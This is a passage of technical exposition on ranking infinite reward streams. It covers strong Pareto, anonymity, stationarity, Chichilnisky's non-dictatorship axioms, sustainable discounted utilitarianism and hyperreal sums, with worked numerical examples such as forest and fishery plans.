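But an agent that satisfies strong Pareto and fixed-step anonymity cannot have stationary preferences. Fixed-step anonymity makes a and b tie, and we saw earlier that stationarity and strong Pareto together rule out this tie. Lauwers proves the conflict by deleting a period instead of adding one, with the help of a third stream:

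d = (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

Swapping the first two rewards of a gives d, so d ties with a and therefore with b. Deleting the 0 at the start of d and b leaves (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and a, which must also tie by stationarity. Since a ties with b, (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) ties with b too. This contradicts strong Pareto, which ranks (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above b because its first reward is higher and the rest are the same.

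If a stationary agent is indifferent to swapping periods 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, it must also be indifferent to the same swaps starting one period later, which exchange periods 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Strong Pareto does not allow the agent to be indifferent to both sets of swaps.

An agent that compares running totals at multiples of k therefore has the same problem as one that uses an ultrafilter. It is indifferent between a and b, but prefers the delayed a if we place a 0 in front of both. Its ranking of two infinite streams depends on whether they begin in an odd or an even period, which is hard to justify for an agent that wants dates not to matter.

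A stationary agent can go slightly beyond finite anonymity. Demichelis and colleagues describe a group of rearrangements that stay within blocks, where almost all blocks contain only one period. For example, the agent may swap periods 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 9 and 10, 16 and 17, and so on. The swaps never end, but they become so rare that the share of periods they affect shrinks to zero. Demichelis and colleagues show that when a stationary ranking that satisfies strong Pareto permits rearrangements defined by blocks in this way, each rearrangement must leave infinitely many periods untouched. They suspect that the same holds for all permitted rearrangements. They also report a result of Mitra's that overtaking and catching-up allow nothing beyond finite anonymity.

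An agent that keeps stationarity and strong Pareto can still prefer a to b, but it is unclear whether this preference shows impatience. Stream b is a with a 0 placed in front, so the agent may object to the empty period rather than the delay. The catching-up rule supports this reading. If we place a 1 in front of a instead, the rule ranks the new stream above a, even though every reward in a still arrives one period later. An agent that simply disliked waiting would have less reason to prefer the new stream.

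### Rules that keep full equal treatment

An agent can instead accept strong anonymity and weaken Pareto. It can still require monotonicity, under which a stream is at least as good as another if its reward is at least as high in every period. Two rules satisfy both axioms. One ranks streams by their infimum, and the other by their limit inferior, the lowest level to which the rewards keep returning. Both rankings are complete, have a real-valued representation and are continuous in the sup norm, so an agent that gives up Pareto can have all the properties that the earlier impossibility theorems ruled out.

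These rules pay no attention to most of a stream. Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, proposed a rule that takes more of it into account. Instead of giving less weight to later periods, the agent gives less weight to better-off ones. If a stream's rewards can be put in ascending order, with x[1] the lowest, x[2] the second lowest and so on, its value is

R(x) = (1 − β) Σ β^(r−1) u(x[r]), with β strictly between 0 and 1

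where the sum runs over the ranks r = 1, 2, 3, .... With β = 1/2 and u(x) = x, the stream (4, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, ...) has the ascending order 1, 2, 4, 5, 5, ... and is worth 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.625 = 2.125. It would be worth the same if the 4, the 1 and the 2 came in any other periods.

Many streams have no ascending order. For instance, (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) has infinitely many 0s, so its 1s would never get a turn. Zuber and Asheim therefore extended the rule with the help of the limit inferior, ℓ. The agent starts from u(ℓ) and subtracts a weighted penalty for each period below ℓ, with the largest weight on the worst period:

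R(x) = u(ℓ) + (1 − β) Σ β^(r−1) (u(x[r]) − u(ℓ))

where the sum now includes only periods with rewards below ℓ.

When rewards never fall over time, this rule gives the same value as ordinary discounting with the factor β. When they do fall, it protects later periods. In the forest example, the discounted sum was higher for the plan that eventually leaves nothing. With u(x) = x, the rank-discounted rule values that plan at 0 and light cutting for ever at 0.25.

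The rule also gives an intermediate answer to Arrow's problem. With β = 0.99, an agent receiving a reward of 100 in every period will give up one period's entire reward if every later reward rises by more than about 1.01, but not if the rise is only 0.001. Zuber and Asheim interpret this as aversion to inequality rather than a preference for earlier periods. A single agent could adopt the rule if it dislikes uneven rewards across its own life, but it has no reason to discount by rank if it values a unit of reward equally in good and bad periods.

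The long-run average distinguishes between more streams, but fewer rearrangements leave it unchanged. The stream in which 99 per cent of rewards are 1 has an average of 0.99, and the stream in which 1 per cent are 1 has an average of 0.01. A rearrangement does not change the average if the ratio of each reward's new position to its old one approaches 1 for later and later rewards, because the share of the first n rewards that moves past period n then shrinks to zero as n grows. Fixed-step rearrangements meet this condition because they never move a reward further than the length of a block.

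| Rule | Value of (0, 5, 5, 5, ...) | Value of the 99% stream | Value of the 1% stream | An improvement the rule ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 5, 5, 5, ...) to (0, 9, 9, 9, ...) |
| Limit inferior | 5 | 0 | 0 | (0, 5, 5, 5, ...) to (5, 5, 5, 5, ...) |
| Rank-discounted, with β = 0.99 and u(x) = x | 4.95 | 0 | 0 | (5, 5, 5, 5, ...) to (9, 5, 5, 5, ...) |
| Long-run average | 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | (5, 5, 5, 5, ...) to (9, 5, 5, 5, ...) |

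The long-run average also stays the same under Fleurbaey and Michel's rearrangement, even though every period improves. The rearrangement never moves a reward by more than two periods, so the average is 1 before and after.

Lauwers (2009) suggests applying two rules in turn. The agent first finds the best streams according to a complete and strongly anonymous rule, then uses a stronger Pareto principle to choose among them. The second stage would let the agent prefer (9, 5, 5, ...) to (5, 5, 5, ...), but it cannot correct a bad decision at the first. If the first stage uses the limit inferior, the agent chooses 0.01 in every period over the stream that has a 1 in 99 per cent of its periods, and the second stage compares only the streams that remain. The long-run average would do better at the first stage, although it is neither complete nor strongly anonymous.

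### Should Pareto or impartiality give way?

The argument for strong anonymity is that if it does not matter which period has which reward, it can seem arbitrary to accept a million swaps but object to infinitely many.

Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, defends Pareto for worlds with infinitely many people. She argues that if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in the first and none are worse off, the first world is better. On this view, the move from (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) to (1, 1, 0, 1, ...) is an improvement because one person gains and nobody loses. We could also describe the move as a rearrangement, but that is irrelevant to the people concerned.

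Askell keeps a weaker kind of impartiality. She does not require a world to be as good as every rearrangement of it, but she holds that the order of two worlds should stay the same if we rearrange the people in both worlds in the same way. Pareto satisfies this condition, since a world that is higher for some people and lower for none stays so whatever we call them. The condition still has a drastic consequence, which we can see by applying her argument to four streams, with each position standing for a person:

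- a = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)
- b = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)
- a′ = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)
- b′ = (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

In both pairs, infinitely many people have 1 in the first stream and 0 in the second, infinitely many have the reverse, and there is nobody else. A single rearrangement therefore turns a into a′ and b into b′. Suppose a is at least as good as b. Then a′ must be at least as good as b′. But b is better than a′ by Pareto, because the second person gains and nobody loses, and b′ is better than a for the same reason. So a is at least as good as b, which is better than a′, which is at least as good as b′, which is better than a. That would make a better than itself, so a cannot be at least as good as b. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that b cannot be at least as good as a, so the two are incomparable.

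Askell concludes that most infinite worlds are incomparable. She accepts this because she thinks giving up Pareto, transitivity or her weaker form of impartiality would be worse. She admits, however, that incomparability creates serious puzzles about which acts are permissible.

In *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen objects to Askell's view. He writes that if someone gives him chocolate ice cream, he seems to be better off, and that we should be able to judge this without much attention to the rest of the cosmos. This is a good reason to keep Pareto, but Askell's view already allows the comparison, as long as the gift leaves everyone else's welfare unchanged. The difficulty arises when an act benefits infinitely many people and harms infinitely many others.

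A more serious objection is that the argument about a and b ignores proportions. It applies equally if 99 of every 100 people have 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, and the remaining person has the reverse. Askell can reply that infinitely many people have no natural order, so there is no fact about what proportion of them are well off. We could line up the same people so that only 1 per cent of the line had 1 in the first world.

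Risk creates another problem for full impartiality. Suppose one plan gives each person an independent 99 per cent chance of getting 1 instead of 0, and another gives each person an independent 1 per cent chance. With probability 1, both plans produce infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so under strong anonymity their outcomes are equally good. Yet everyone would choose the first plan for themselves. In a paper listed on PhilPeople, the philosopher Jacob Nebel also raises a problem for impartiality about infinite rearrangements under risk.

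Askell's reply about proportions does not apply when the positions are periods in one agent's life. Periods come in a fixed order, so the share of good periods among the first thousand does not depend on how we list them. An agent can therefore treat its periods equally without accepting that every infinite rearrangement leaves a stream equally good, or even that rearranging two streams in the same way preserves their ranking. The agent has good reason to keep strong Pareto, since a reward in one period takes nothing away from any other. If it also wants stationary preferences, it must settle for a condition much weaker than fixed-step anonymity.

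## Can one preference give weight to both the present and the infinite future?

An agent can weaken equal treatment until it no longer concerns individual periods. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed this in the 1990s, when governments had adopted sustainable development as a goal but economists had not agreed on a definition. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, Chichilnisky (1996) requires only that neither the present nor the future alone decide every comparison. Her periods are generations, but she notes that the theory also covers agents who live forever and evaluate their own futures.

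### Two kinds of dictatorship

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. A ranking is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks stream x above stream y, that preference depends only on some opening stretch of the two streams. More exactly, there is a date N such that, for every period T after N, x still ranks above y however we change the rewards after T in both streams.

A ranking is a dictatorship of the future if it depends only on the tails of the reward streams. Whenever stream x is better than stream y, x remains better after we replace the first T rewards of both streams with any others, however large T is.

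A discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present, meaning that whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is a date after which no change in rewards can reverse the ranking. With a factor of 0.95 and weights that add up to 1, the rewards after period 59 contribute at most 0.0485 to a stream's value. If x is worth 0.1 more than y, replacing both tails changes the difference by at most 0.097, so x stays ahead. A smaller lead or a factor closer to 1 makes the date later. This property is close to myopia, but it also covers cases where the better stream gets worse in the distant future.

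The limit inferior is a dictatorship of the future. It ranks a stream that gives 0 for a million periods and 0.6 in every period after that above one that gives 0.5 in every period. Changing any finite number of rewards cannot reverse this ranking.

Chichilnisky requires a ranking to be neither a dictatorship of the present nor a dictatorship of the future. An agent that accepts finite anonymity and strong Pareto meets both requirements. Its ranking cannot be a dictatorship of the present, because it would then be myopic, which we saw these two conditions rule out. It cannot be a dictatorship of the future either, because the agent values a single early unit.

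So the new axioms are weaker than equal treatment, given strong Pareto. They also rule out fewer criteria than Chichilnisky suggests. She says every earlier criterion fails, but she rejects overtaking and Ramsey's criterion because they are incomplete. Lauwers points out that the Basu–Mitra rule and the rules based on fixed-step anonymity satisfy both non-dictatorship axioms and lack only completeness.

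### What the axioms imply

Chichilnisky wanted a complete ranking with a real-valued representation, so she added strong Pareto, sup-norm continuity and a condition that she calls independence. This condition is stronger than Koopmans' axiom of the same name. It says that the rate at which the agent trades a reward in one period for a reward in another never depends on how high the rewards are. The value of the sum of two streams is then the sum of their values. Her theorem states that every preference with these properties has the form

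C(x) = Σ λt xt + φ(x)

where the weights λt are positive and have a finite sum, and φ is not zero everywhere but gives 0 to any stream with only finitely many non-zero rewards. It follows that φ depends only on the tail. Changing the first thousand rewards of a stream amounts to adding a stream that is zero after period 1,000, and φ gives that stream nothing.

Splitting up a stream's value shows where the two parts come from. Let the weight λt be the value of a single unit in period t. The first T weights add up to the value of a stream with a 1 in each of the first T periods, which is at most the value of (1, 1, 1, ...), so the weights have a finite sum.

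The value of any stream x is λ1x1 + ... + λTxT plus the value of x with its first T rewards set to 0. As T grows, the first part approaches the weighted sum Σ λt xt, so the second part must also approach a limit, which is φ(x). If φ were always 0, the agent would follow a weighted sum with a finite total weight, which is a dictatorship of the present. If the weights were all 0, only φ would be left, and the ranking would be a dictatorship of the future.

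Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky (1999), in *Intergenerational Choice*, separate the two parts with what they call the "departing train", the stream (0, ..., 0, 1, 1, 1, ...) in which the 1s begin later and later. Its value falls towards zero under a discounted sum, but towards φ(1, 1, 1, ...), which is positive, under Chichilnisky's preference.

Mathematicians describe the two parts as measures, which give a weight to each set of dates. A measure is finitely additive if the combined weight of two sets with no dates in common is the sum of their weights. It is countably additive if the same is true of any infinite sequence of such sets. The weights of single dates then determine the weight of every set, as in Σ λt xt.

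A purely finitely additive measure gives no weight to any finite set of dates. A set's long-run share of all dates behaves the same way, where it exists. The even dates have a share of 1/2 and the multiples of ten have 1/10, but each single date has a share of 0. Countable additivity fails because these zeros add up to 0, while all the dates together have a share of 1. Lauwers cites a 1952 paper by Yosida and Hewitt for the general result that a finitely additive measure splits into a countably additive part and a purely finitely additive part.

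### How much weight saves the forest?

In the forest example, the felling plan can reach a discounted value of 0.3025 even though it eventually leaves nothing, while light cutting gives 0.25 forever.

Suppose an agent gives weight 1 − θ to the discounted sum and weight θ to the level that rewards approach in the long run. Light cutting is worth 0.25 whatever θ is. The felling plan's rewards approach 0, so the plan is worth at most (1 − θ) × 0.3025. This is less than 0.25 when θ is greater than 1 − 0.25/0.3025, or about 0.174, so above that threshold the agent is certain to keep the forest.

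| Long-run weight θ | Best felling plan | Light cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3025 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.272 | 0.25 |
| 0.174 | just under 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.212 | 0.25 |

Lowering the discount rate cannot achieve this, because it only postpones the ruin. Chichilnisky (1996) uses a version of the forest case without numbers to explain a theorem that plans close to the discounted optimum are not, in general, close to the optimum under her preference.

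The axioms do not require θ to be large enough to stop the agent from felling the forest, though. An agent with θ = 0.1 satisfies both axioms and fells it, as does one with θ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Koopmans' axioms likewise left the discount rate open.

The long-run term also makes no difference when no positive level of consumption can be sustained for ever. In David Gale's cake problem, every plan's consumption approaches zero, so φ is the same for all of them and the agent eats the cake as a discounter would. Chichilnisky credits this result to Geoffrey Heal. She adds that if people also benefit from the stock that is left, as they might from a standing forest, the best plan preserves some of it for ever. How much it preserves depends on the weight given to the long run.

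### The periods in between

A more serious objection is that the preference gives weight to the infinite future as a whole but almost none to any particular distant period. The weights λt have a finite sum, so they must become tiny at late dates, and changing rewards in any finite number of periods has no effect on φ.

Consider an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 who expects 0.25 in every period. It can get an extra 0.17 today if it gives up all reward from period 501 to period 1,000,500, after which it receives 0.25 again. The extra reward adds 0.0017 to the discounted sum, and the million empty periods subtract about 0.0016, although the undiscounted loss is 250,000. The long-run level stays the same, so the agent accepts for any θ below 1, and it would also accept a billion empty periods.

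A preference can also fail to protect some infinite sets of dates. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky describe one that adds a long-run term for even dates only to a weighted sum over all dates. It satisfies both non-dictatorship axioms, but permanent ruin in every odd period would not affect its long-run term.

Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky prove that φ can't give positive weight to every infinite set of dates. As in Basu and Mitra's proof, we can match each date with a fraction between 0 and 1. For each real number in that range, we choose an infinite set of dates whose fractions approach it. Any two of these sets share only finitely many dates, and φ gives no weight to those, so the weights of any collection of the sets add up to no more than the weight of all dates. If that total is 1, at most 100 sets can have a weight of 0.01 or more, at most 1,000 can have a weight of 0.001 or more, and so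 on. We could therefore list all the sets with positive weight. But there is a set for every real number between 0 and 1, and no list can contain all of those numbers, so some of the sets must have no weight.

This limitation is easier to accept than the one about finite stretches. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky observe that there is little need to protect prime-numbered years as a group, for instance. They suggest arranging possible events in a branching tree and protecting the long-run consequences of each event. An agent can also avoid neglecting the odd dates by using the long-run average for φ wherever that average exists.

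### Can the agent write down its long-run term?

If a stream's rewards approach a limit, φ must equal θ times that limit. But (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) has no limit, and the axioms allow its φ to be anything from 0 to θ, as long as the φ values of this stream and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) add up to θ. An agent that wants to compare all bounded streams must make such choices for every pattern, including patterns whose running averages never settle, and φ must be additive across all of them.

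Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, uses the Hahn–Banach theorem to extend the limit to all bounded streams, and writes that the extension "exists and can be constructed". A free ultrafilter also gives such an extension. But Lauwers showed that no purely finitely additive map can be explicitly described. Although the agent's preference has a continuous, additive, real-valued representation, nobody can work out the value of every stream, so having a utility function does not guarantee that an agent can state its preferences.

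The first of two repairs, which Chichilnisky adopted in 2009, is to compare only streams whose long-run behaviour is well defined and finite. If an agent faces only streams that eventually repeat, it can use the long-run average, which is explicit, additive and defined for every such stream.

The second repair keeps all bounded streams and replaces φ with the limit inferior. The resulting preference is complete, continuous and explicit, and it satisfies strong Pareto because the weighted sum does. But it is not additive, because the streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) each have a limit inferior of 0, while their sum has a limit inferior of 1. It also makes the agent very cautious about the long run. The long-run term is 0 even for a stream that gives a reward of 1 in 999 of every 1,000 periods and 0 in the other.

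### Plans that the agent keeps putting off

Adding a long-run term to a discounted sum breaks stationarity. Placing the same reward in front of two streams shrinks the difference between their discounted sums but not the difference between their long-run levels. Delay therefore increases the relative weight of the long-run term.

An agent with θ = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99 fells the forest if it must choose today, because the best felling plan is worth 0.272 and light cutting 0.25. If the choice instead concerns what happens after the next 64 periods, which will give 0.25 each either way, the felling plan's advantage in the discounted part falls from 0.047 to just under 0.025. Its disadvantage in the long-run part is still 0.025, so the agent now prefers light cutting. But if it applies the same preference afresh in period 65, it fells the forest.

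The agent could be time-consistent by keeping its original weights, but the long run would then count for more and more relative to the near future. The date when the agent first formed its preferences would also always matter.

Another problem is that there may be no best plan. Suppose a fishery gives 0.6 a period while a fleet fishes hard. If the fleet rests for one period, which gives 0, the stock recovers and gives 0.7 in every later period. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 and θ = 0.5 values an immediate rest at 0.63, a rest after 10 periods at 0.6479, and a rest after 20 periods at 0.6498. The value keeps rising towards 0.65 the longer the fleet postpones the rest, so any plan that includes a rest can be improved by postponing it further. But if the fleet never rests, the value is only 0.6, which is lower than under any of those plans.

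The long-run term is the same whenever the recovery comes, but the discounted sum is higher the later it comes. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* cites work by Figuières and Tidball on this problem in models of natural resources. For a renewable resource where people benefit from both the stock and what they take from it, Chichilnisky's 1997 paper states that an optimal plan exists if and only if the discount rate falls to zero over time. The plan then approaches the constant combination of stock and consumption that gives the highest sustainable utility, which she calls the green golden rule.

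In the fishery, too, a falling discount rate restores a best plan without ensuring that the agent follows it. If the weight on period t is proportional to 1/t², the discount rate falls to zero, and the best plan is to fish hard for 12 periods and rest in the 13th. Resting one period later would add 0.6 in period 13 and lose 0.7 in period 14, and the weights on those periods are close enough that the weighted loss exceeds the weighted gain. But an agent that starts afresh in period 13 will again want to fish hard for 12 more periods.

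In the renewable-resource model, the path that maximizes a discounted sum approaches the green golden rule if the discount rate falls to zero, even without a long-run term. So when an optimum exists, the agent approaches the green golden rule because the rate falls, and neither non-dictatorship axiom requires a falling rate.

Chichilnisky defends falling discount rates with what she calls tentative evidence about human choices. People seemed to discount projects at 15 per cent or more a year over up to about five years, at perhaps 10 per cent over ten years, and at about 2 per cent over a century. She compares this with hearing, where people respond less to a given increase in sound when the initial sound is louder. In her formula, the weight on a date is a negative power of that date. She says that any negative power will do, which is not quite right, since the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... have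 an infinite sum. The evidence also shows only how people do choose, and a single agent that keeps postponing its own plans has reason to distrust a preference of this kind.

She has a better answer to the complaint that infinity is an artefact of the model. When the horizon is finite and every period has equal weight, the best plan for the same resource stays near the green golden rule for more and more of the time as the horizon grows. An agent that aims for that level therefore does roughly what a patient agent with a long but finite life would do for most of that life.

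### Discounting only when the future is better

In *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, Geir Asheim, Tapan Mitra and Bertil Tungodden prove that, within Koopmans' framework, no complete ranking that satisfies monotonicity and a weak form of continuity can also satisfy all of stationarity, independence and the two non-dictatorship axioms. Chichilnisky's preferences give up stationarity, whereas Asheim and his colleagues keep it and give up independence, in particular Koopmans' condition that the ranking of pairs of first and second rewards must not depend on later rewards.

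They find this condition questionable on ethical grounds. One might prefer (1, 4, 5, 5, 5, ...) to (2, 2, 5, 5, 5, ...), since a large gain for the second-worst period outweighs a small loss for the worst. But if the later rewards are 2s instead of 5s, the same trade takes from the worst period to benefit the best one, so it seems reasonable to prefer (2, 2, 2, ...) to (1, 4, 2, 2, ...).

In place of this condition, they introduce Hammond equity for the future, which applies to streams where the present is better off than a constant future. If the present gives something up, all later periods gain equally, and the present remains better off, the new stream must be at least as good as the old one. For example, (5, 2, 2, ...) and (5, 1.001, 1.001, ...) must both be at least as good as (10, 1, 1, ...).

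A discounted sum with a factor of 0.95 violates this axiom because it assigns 1.45 to (10, 1, 1, ...) and about 1.20 to (5, 1.001, 1.001, ...). Yet the axiom is weaker than ordinary Hammond equity, and it also follows from the principle that lossless transfers from better periods to worse ones do no harm. In this example, we can split the present's loss of 5 into 10,000 transfers of 0.0005, each to a different later period. None of these transfers does harm, and then raising all the later rewards to 1.001 can only help.

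The simplest rule that satisfies the axiom is sustainable discounted utilitarianism. With β strictly between 0 and 1, it gives a stream the value

S(x) = (1 − β)u(x1) + βS(x2, x3, ...) if u(x1) is no greater than S(x2, x3, ...)

S(x) = S(x2, x3, ...) otherwise

The agent takes the first reward into account only if it is no better than the value of everything that follows. To calculate S, the agent uses the limit inferior of the utilities as the starting value at some late date T, works back to period 1 with the formula, and then lets T grow. With β = 1/2 and u(x) = x, the stream (2, 5, 5, ...) has value 3.5 and (1, 2, 5, 5, ...) has value 2.25. Adding a 4 to the front of the second stream leaves its value at 2.25, because 4 is more than 2.25 and does not count. An ordinary discounted sum would give 3.125.

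The next table compares three rules with a discount factor of 0.99 and u(x) = x. The middle rule uses the limit inferior with θ = 0.3.

| Stream | Discounted sum | Discounted sum with long-run term | Sustainable discounted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for ever | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Felling plan that leaves nothing after period 158 | 0.3025 | 0.2118 | 0 |
| 1 in period 1, then 0.25 for ever | 0.2575 | 0.2553 | 0.25 |
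| 0.25, except for 0 in periods 501 to 1,000,500 | 0.2484 | 0.2489 | Almost 0 |

The last row shows that the sustainable discounted rule protects the periods in between, which Chichilnisky's preference neglects. If the present is better off than what follows, the agent values the stream as the agent would at the start of the bad times, however far away they are. The agent discounts only when rewards are improving. The rule also limits the sacrifices that worried Arrow, because it gives the present extra weight when the present would end up worse off than the future.

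The rule is stationary, so an agent that reapplies it each period carries out its earlier plans. In a renewable-resource model much like Chichilnisky's, Asheim and his colleagues prove that an optimal plan exists if the initial stock is at or above the green golden rule level. Under that plan, neither the stock nor the agent's well-being ever falls below its green golden rule level.

As Lauwers notes, the rule violates even weak Pareto, because it treats (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) and (0, 0, 0, ...) as equally good. The table's third row shows another Pareto violation, since a windfall in period 1 adds nothing to the value of a steady stream.

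An agent cannot avoid this by choosing a different rule that satisfies the same equity axiom. Suppose it prefers (10, 1, 1, ...) to (1, 1, 1, ...). By Hammond equity for the future, (1.02, 1.01, 1.01, ...) is at least as good as (10, 1, 1, ...), and so is (1.0002, 1.0001, 1.0001, ...). Streams of this form can come as close to (1, 1, 1, ...) as we like, so by continuity (1, 1, 1, ...) must be at least as good as (10, 1, 1, ...), which contradicts the supposed preference.

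A planner might accept this to protect later generations from a wealthy present. It is much harder to accept for a single agent, because a windfall today does not change the agent's later rewards.

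## Do infinite and infinitesimal values remove the conflict?

Basu and Mitra's theorem shows only that a patient, strongly Paretian agent cannot score streams with real numbers. The agent could use hyperreal numbers instead. These include the reals, infinite numbers larger than every real, and infinitesimals, which are closer to zero than any nonzero real. Pivato's *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions* (2008) uses hyperreals to value every stream without discounting, even those whose rewards grow exponentially. Ord had the same idea independently and has since made it part of a general theory of infinite sums.

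### From running totals to hyperreal numbers

Every infinite sequence of real numbers defines a hyperreal number. Two sequences define the same number if they agree at a large set of positions, where a set is large if it belongs to a fixed free ultrafilter. One number is greater than another if its sequence has the greater term at a large set of positions. We add and multiply hyperreal numbers by adding and multiplying their sequences term by term.

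The sequence 5, 5, 5, ... defines the ordinary number 5. The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... defines an infinite number called ω, which is greater than a million because all but finitely many of its terms are. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... defines the infinitesimal 1/ω.

The value of a stream is the hyperreal number that its running totals define.

| Stream | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) | 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | ω |
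| (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) | 2, 4, 6, 8, ... | 2ω |
| (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) | 0, 1, 2, 3, ... | ω − 1 |
| (1, 2, 3, 4, ...) | 1, 3, 6, 10, ... | ω(ω + 1)/2 |
| (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) | 1, 3, 7, 15, ... | 2^ω − 1 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, ...) | 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, ... | 1 − 1/2^ω |

If we add c to the reward in period 50, every running total from period 50 on rises by c. The first 49 totals stay the same, but a finite set of totals doesn't affect the stream's hyperreal value, so that value rises by exactly c. The same is true for any other period. Adding c to every period raises the value by cω. Hyperreal values therefore reflect both a finite gain and a gain in every period, whereas the long-run average reflects only the second and the ordinary infinite sum reflects neither.

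### Which axioms hold?

These values order streams in the same way as the ultrafilter ranking, so the ranking is complete and satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto. They also give the agent a utility function. Basu and Mitra's proof does not rule this out, because it relies on every interval of the real line containing a rational number, and the interval from ω to ω + 1 contains none.

The hyperreals lack the Archimedean property, which requires that for any two positive numbers, enough copies of the smaller add up to more than the larger. No finite number of 1s adds up to ω. A permanent gain of 0.001 per period is worth 0.001ω, so the agent will give up any finite amount for it, as in Arrow's example.

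The ranking also violates sup-norm continuity, as the Diamond–Yaari theorem implies it must. The stream (ε, ε, ε, ...) approaches the zero stream as ε shrinks to 0, but its value, εω, is infinite for every positive real ε.

Without continuity, the agent can satisfy Hammond equity for the future and still value a windfall today. It values (10, 1, 1, ...) at ω + 9, which is more than ω, the value of (1, 1, 1, ...), but less than the value of (5, 1.001, 1.001, ...). In *Divergent Mathematical Treatments in Utility Theory*, the philosopher Davide Rizza (2015) makes the stronger claim that hyperreal sums favour any sacrifice today that makes every later period better off. This is not true if the later gains shrink quickly. The stream (0, 1/4, 1/8, ...) is worth just under 1/2, so the agent prefers (1, 0, 0, ...).

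The ultrafilter ranking oddly prefers (1, 0, 0, ...) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), and the difference in value can now be measured as the infinitesimal 1/2^ω. Ord suggests rounding off such differences where they are unwanted. The ranking would still satisfy strong Pareto, because raising a reward raises the stream's value by at least a positive real amount.

### What holds on every ultrafilter

Some values depend on the ultrafilter. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, .... The sum is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd dates form a large set and −ω/2 if the even dates do. Ord notes that under the continuum hypothesis, every ultrafilter produces hyperreals with the same structure. But that does not determine whether this sum is positive or negative.

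Ord considers leaving such sums undefined or committing to one ultrafilter, but he prefers to assert only what is true on every ultrafilter. For example, on every ultrafilter the sum above is infinite and adding 7 to one of its terms raises it by exactly 7, but whether the sum is positive is indeterminate.

This policy makes the ranking incomplete again. One stream has a higher value than another on every free ultrafilter exactly when its running total is higher at all but finitely many dates. Ord points out that this is the overtaking criterion, so a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) remain unranked.

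The agent can compare slightly more pairs of streams by also preferring one stream to another when it is at least as good on every ultrafilter and better on some. This gives the catching-up rule, which still cannot compare p = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...) with q = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...).

Ord also raises the possibility of averaging over ultrafilters, though nobody has yet defined a suitable average over all of them. If half the ultrafilters count the odd dates as large, the average value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... is 1/4. Abel summation, which multiplies later terms by powers of a discount factor and lets the factor approach 1, gives the same answer. Jonsson and Voorneveld's limit of discounting is Abel summation applied to the differences between streams, and it makes p and q tie.

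### How a shared reward changes the ranking

We saw with a and b that a ranking based on one ultrafilter violates stationarity. The streams p and q show how badly.

The running total of p minus that of q cycles through 1, 0, −1, 0 for ever. Dates fall into four classes according to their remainder after division by 4. Under a free ultrafilter, exactly one of these classes is large. Two classes cannot both be large, because their overlap would then be large, and it is empty. If no class were large, all four complements would be large, and so would their overlap, which is also empty.

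The large class therefore determines how p and q compare. If we put the same reward in front of both streams, the lead becomes 0, 1, 0, −1, repeated.

| Large class of dates | p and q | After one shared reward | After two shared rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9, ... | p is better | Tie | q is better |
| 2, 6, 10, ... | Tie | p is better | Tie |
| 3, 7, 11, ... | q is better | Tie | p is better |
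| 4, 8, 12, ... | Tie | q is better | Tie |

Whichever class is large, one shared reward turns a strict preference into a tie or vice versa. Two shared rewards can reverse a strict preference, which never happens with a and b.

Suppose the first class is large and the agent must choose whether p or q follows two fixed periods. It chooses q. If it restarts its count of dates after those periods, it prefers p. It can stick to its plan by keeping the original calendar, but then its choice between p and q depends on when that calendar began.

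Ord mentions a similar alternative for integrals, in which the infinite end point moves with the starting point. Delaying a stream then no longer changes its value. But the agent loses an equally basic property of sums, that the value of the whole is the value of an opening stretch plus the value of the rest.

Some ultrafilters seem less arbitrary than others. We can choose one in which the multiples of 2, of 3, of 4 and so on each form a large set. The agent then treats p and q as equally good and satisfies fixed-step anonymity. But if we put the same reward at the start of both streams, the agent prefers q.

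### Pivato's representation theorems

In *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, Pivato (2011) starts from a ranking rather than from hyperreal numbers, and asks when some kind of sum can represent it. He first considers rankings that compare two streams exactly when they differ in finitely many periods. Such a ranking satisfies finite anonymity and separability if and only if it compares total utilities. Separability means that periods in which two streams agree do not affect their order.

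The utilities can belong to any linearly ordered abelian group, not just the real numbers. In such a group, we can add, subtract and compare any two members, and adding the same amount to both never changes their order.

Even leximin, which seems to be the opposite of adding up rewards, has this form. Each possible reward level has its own slot, and a reward's utility is −1 in the slot for its level and 0 in all others. The better of two totals is the one that is higher in the lowest slot where they differ. For the openings (1, 4) and (2, 2), that is the slot for level 1, where the totals are −1 and 0, so (2, 2) is better.

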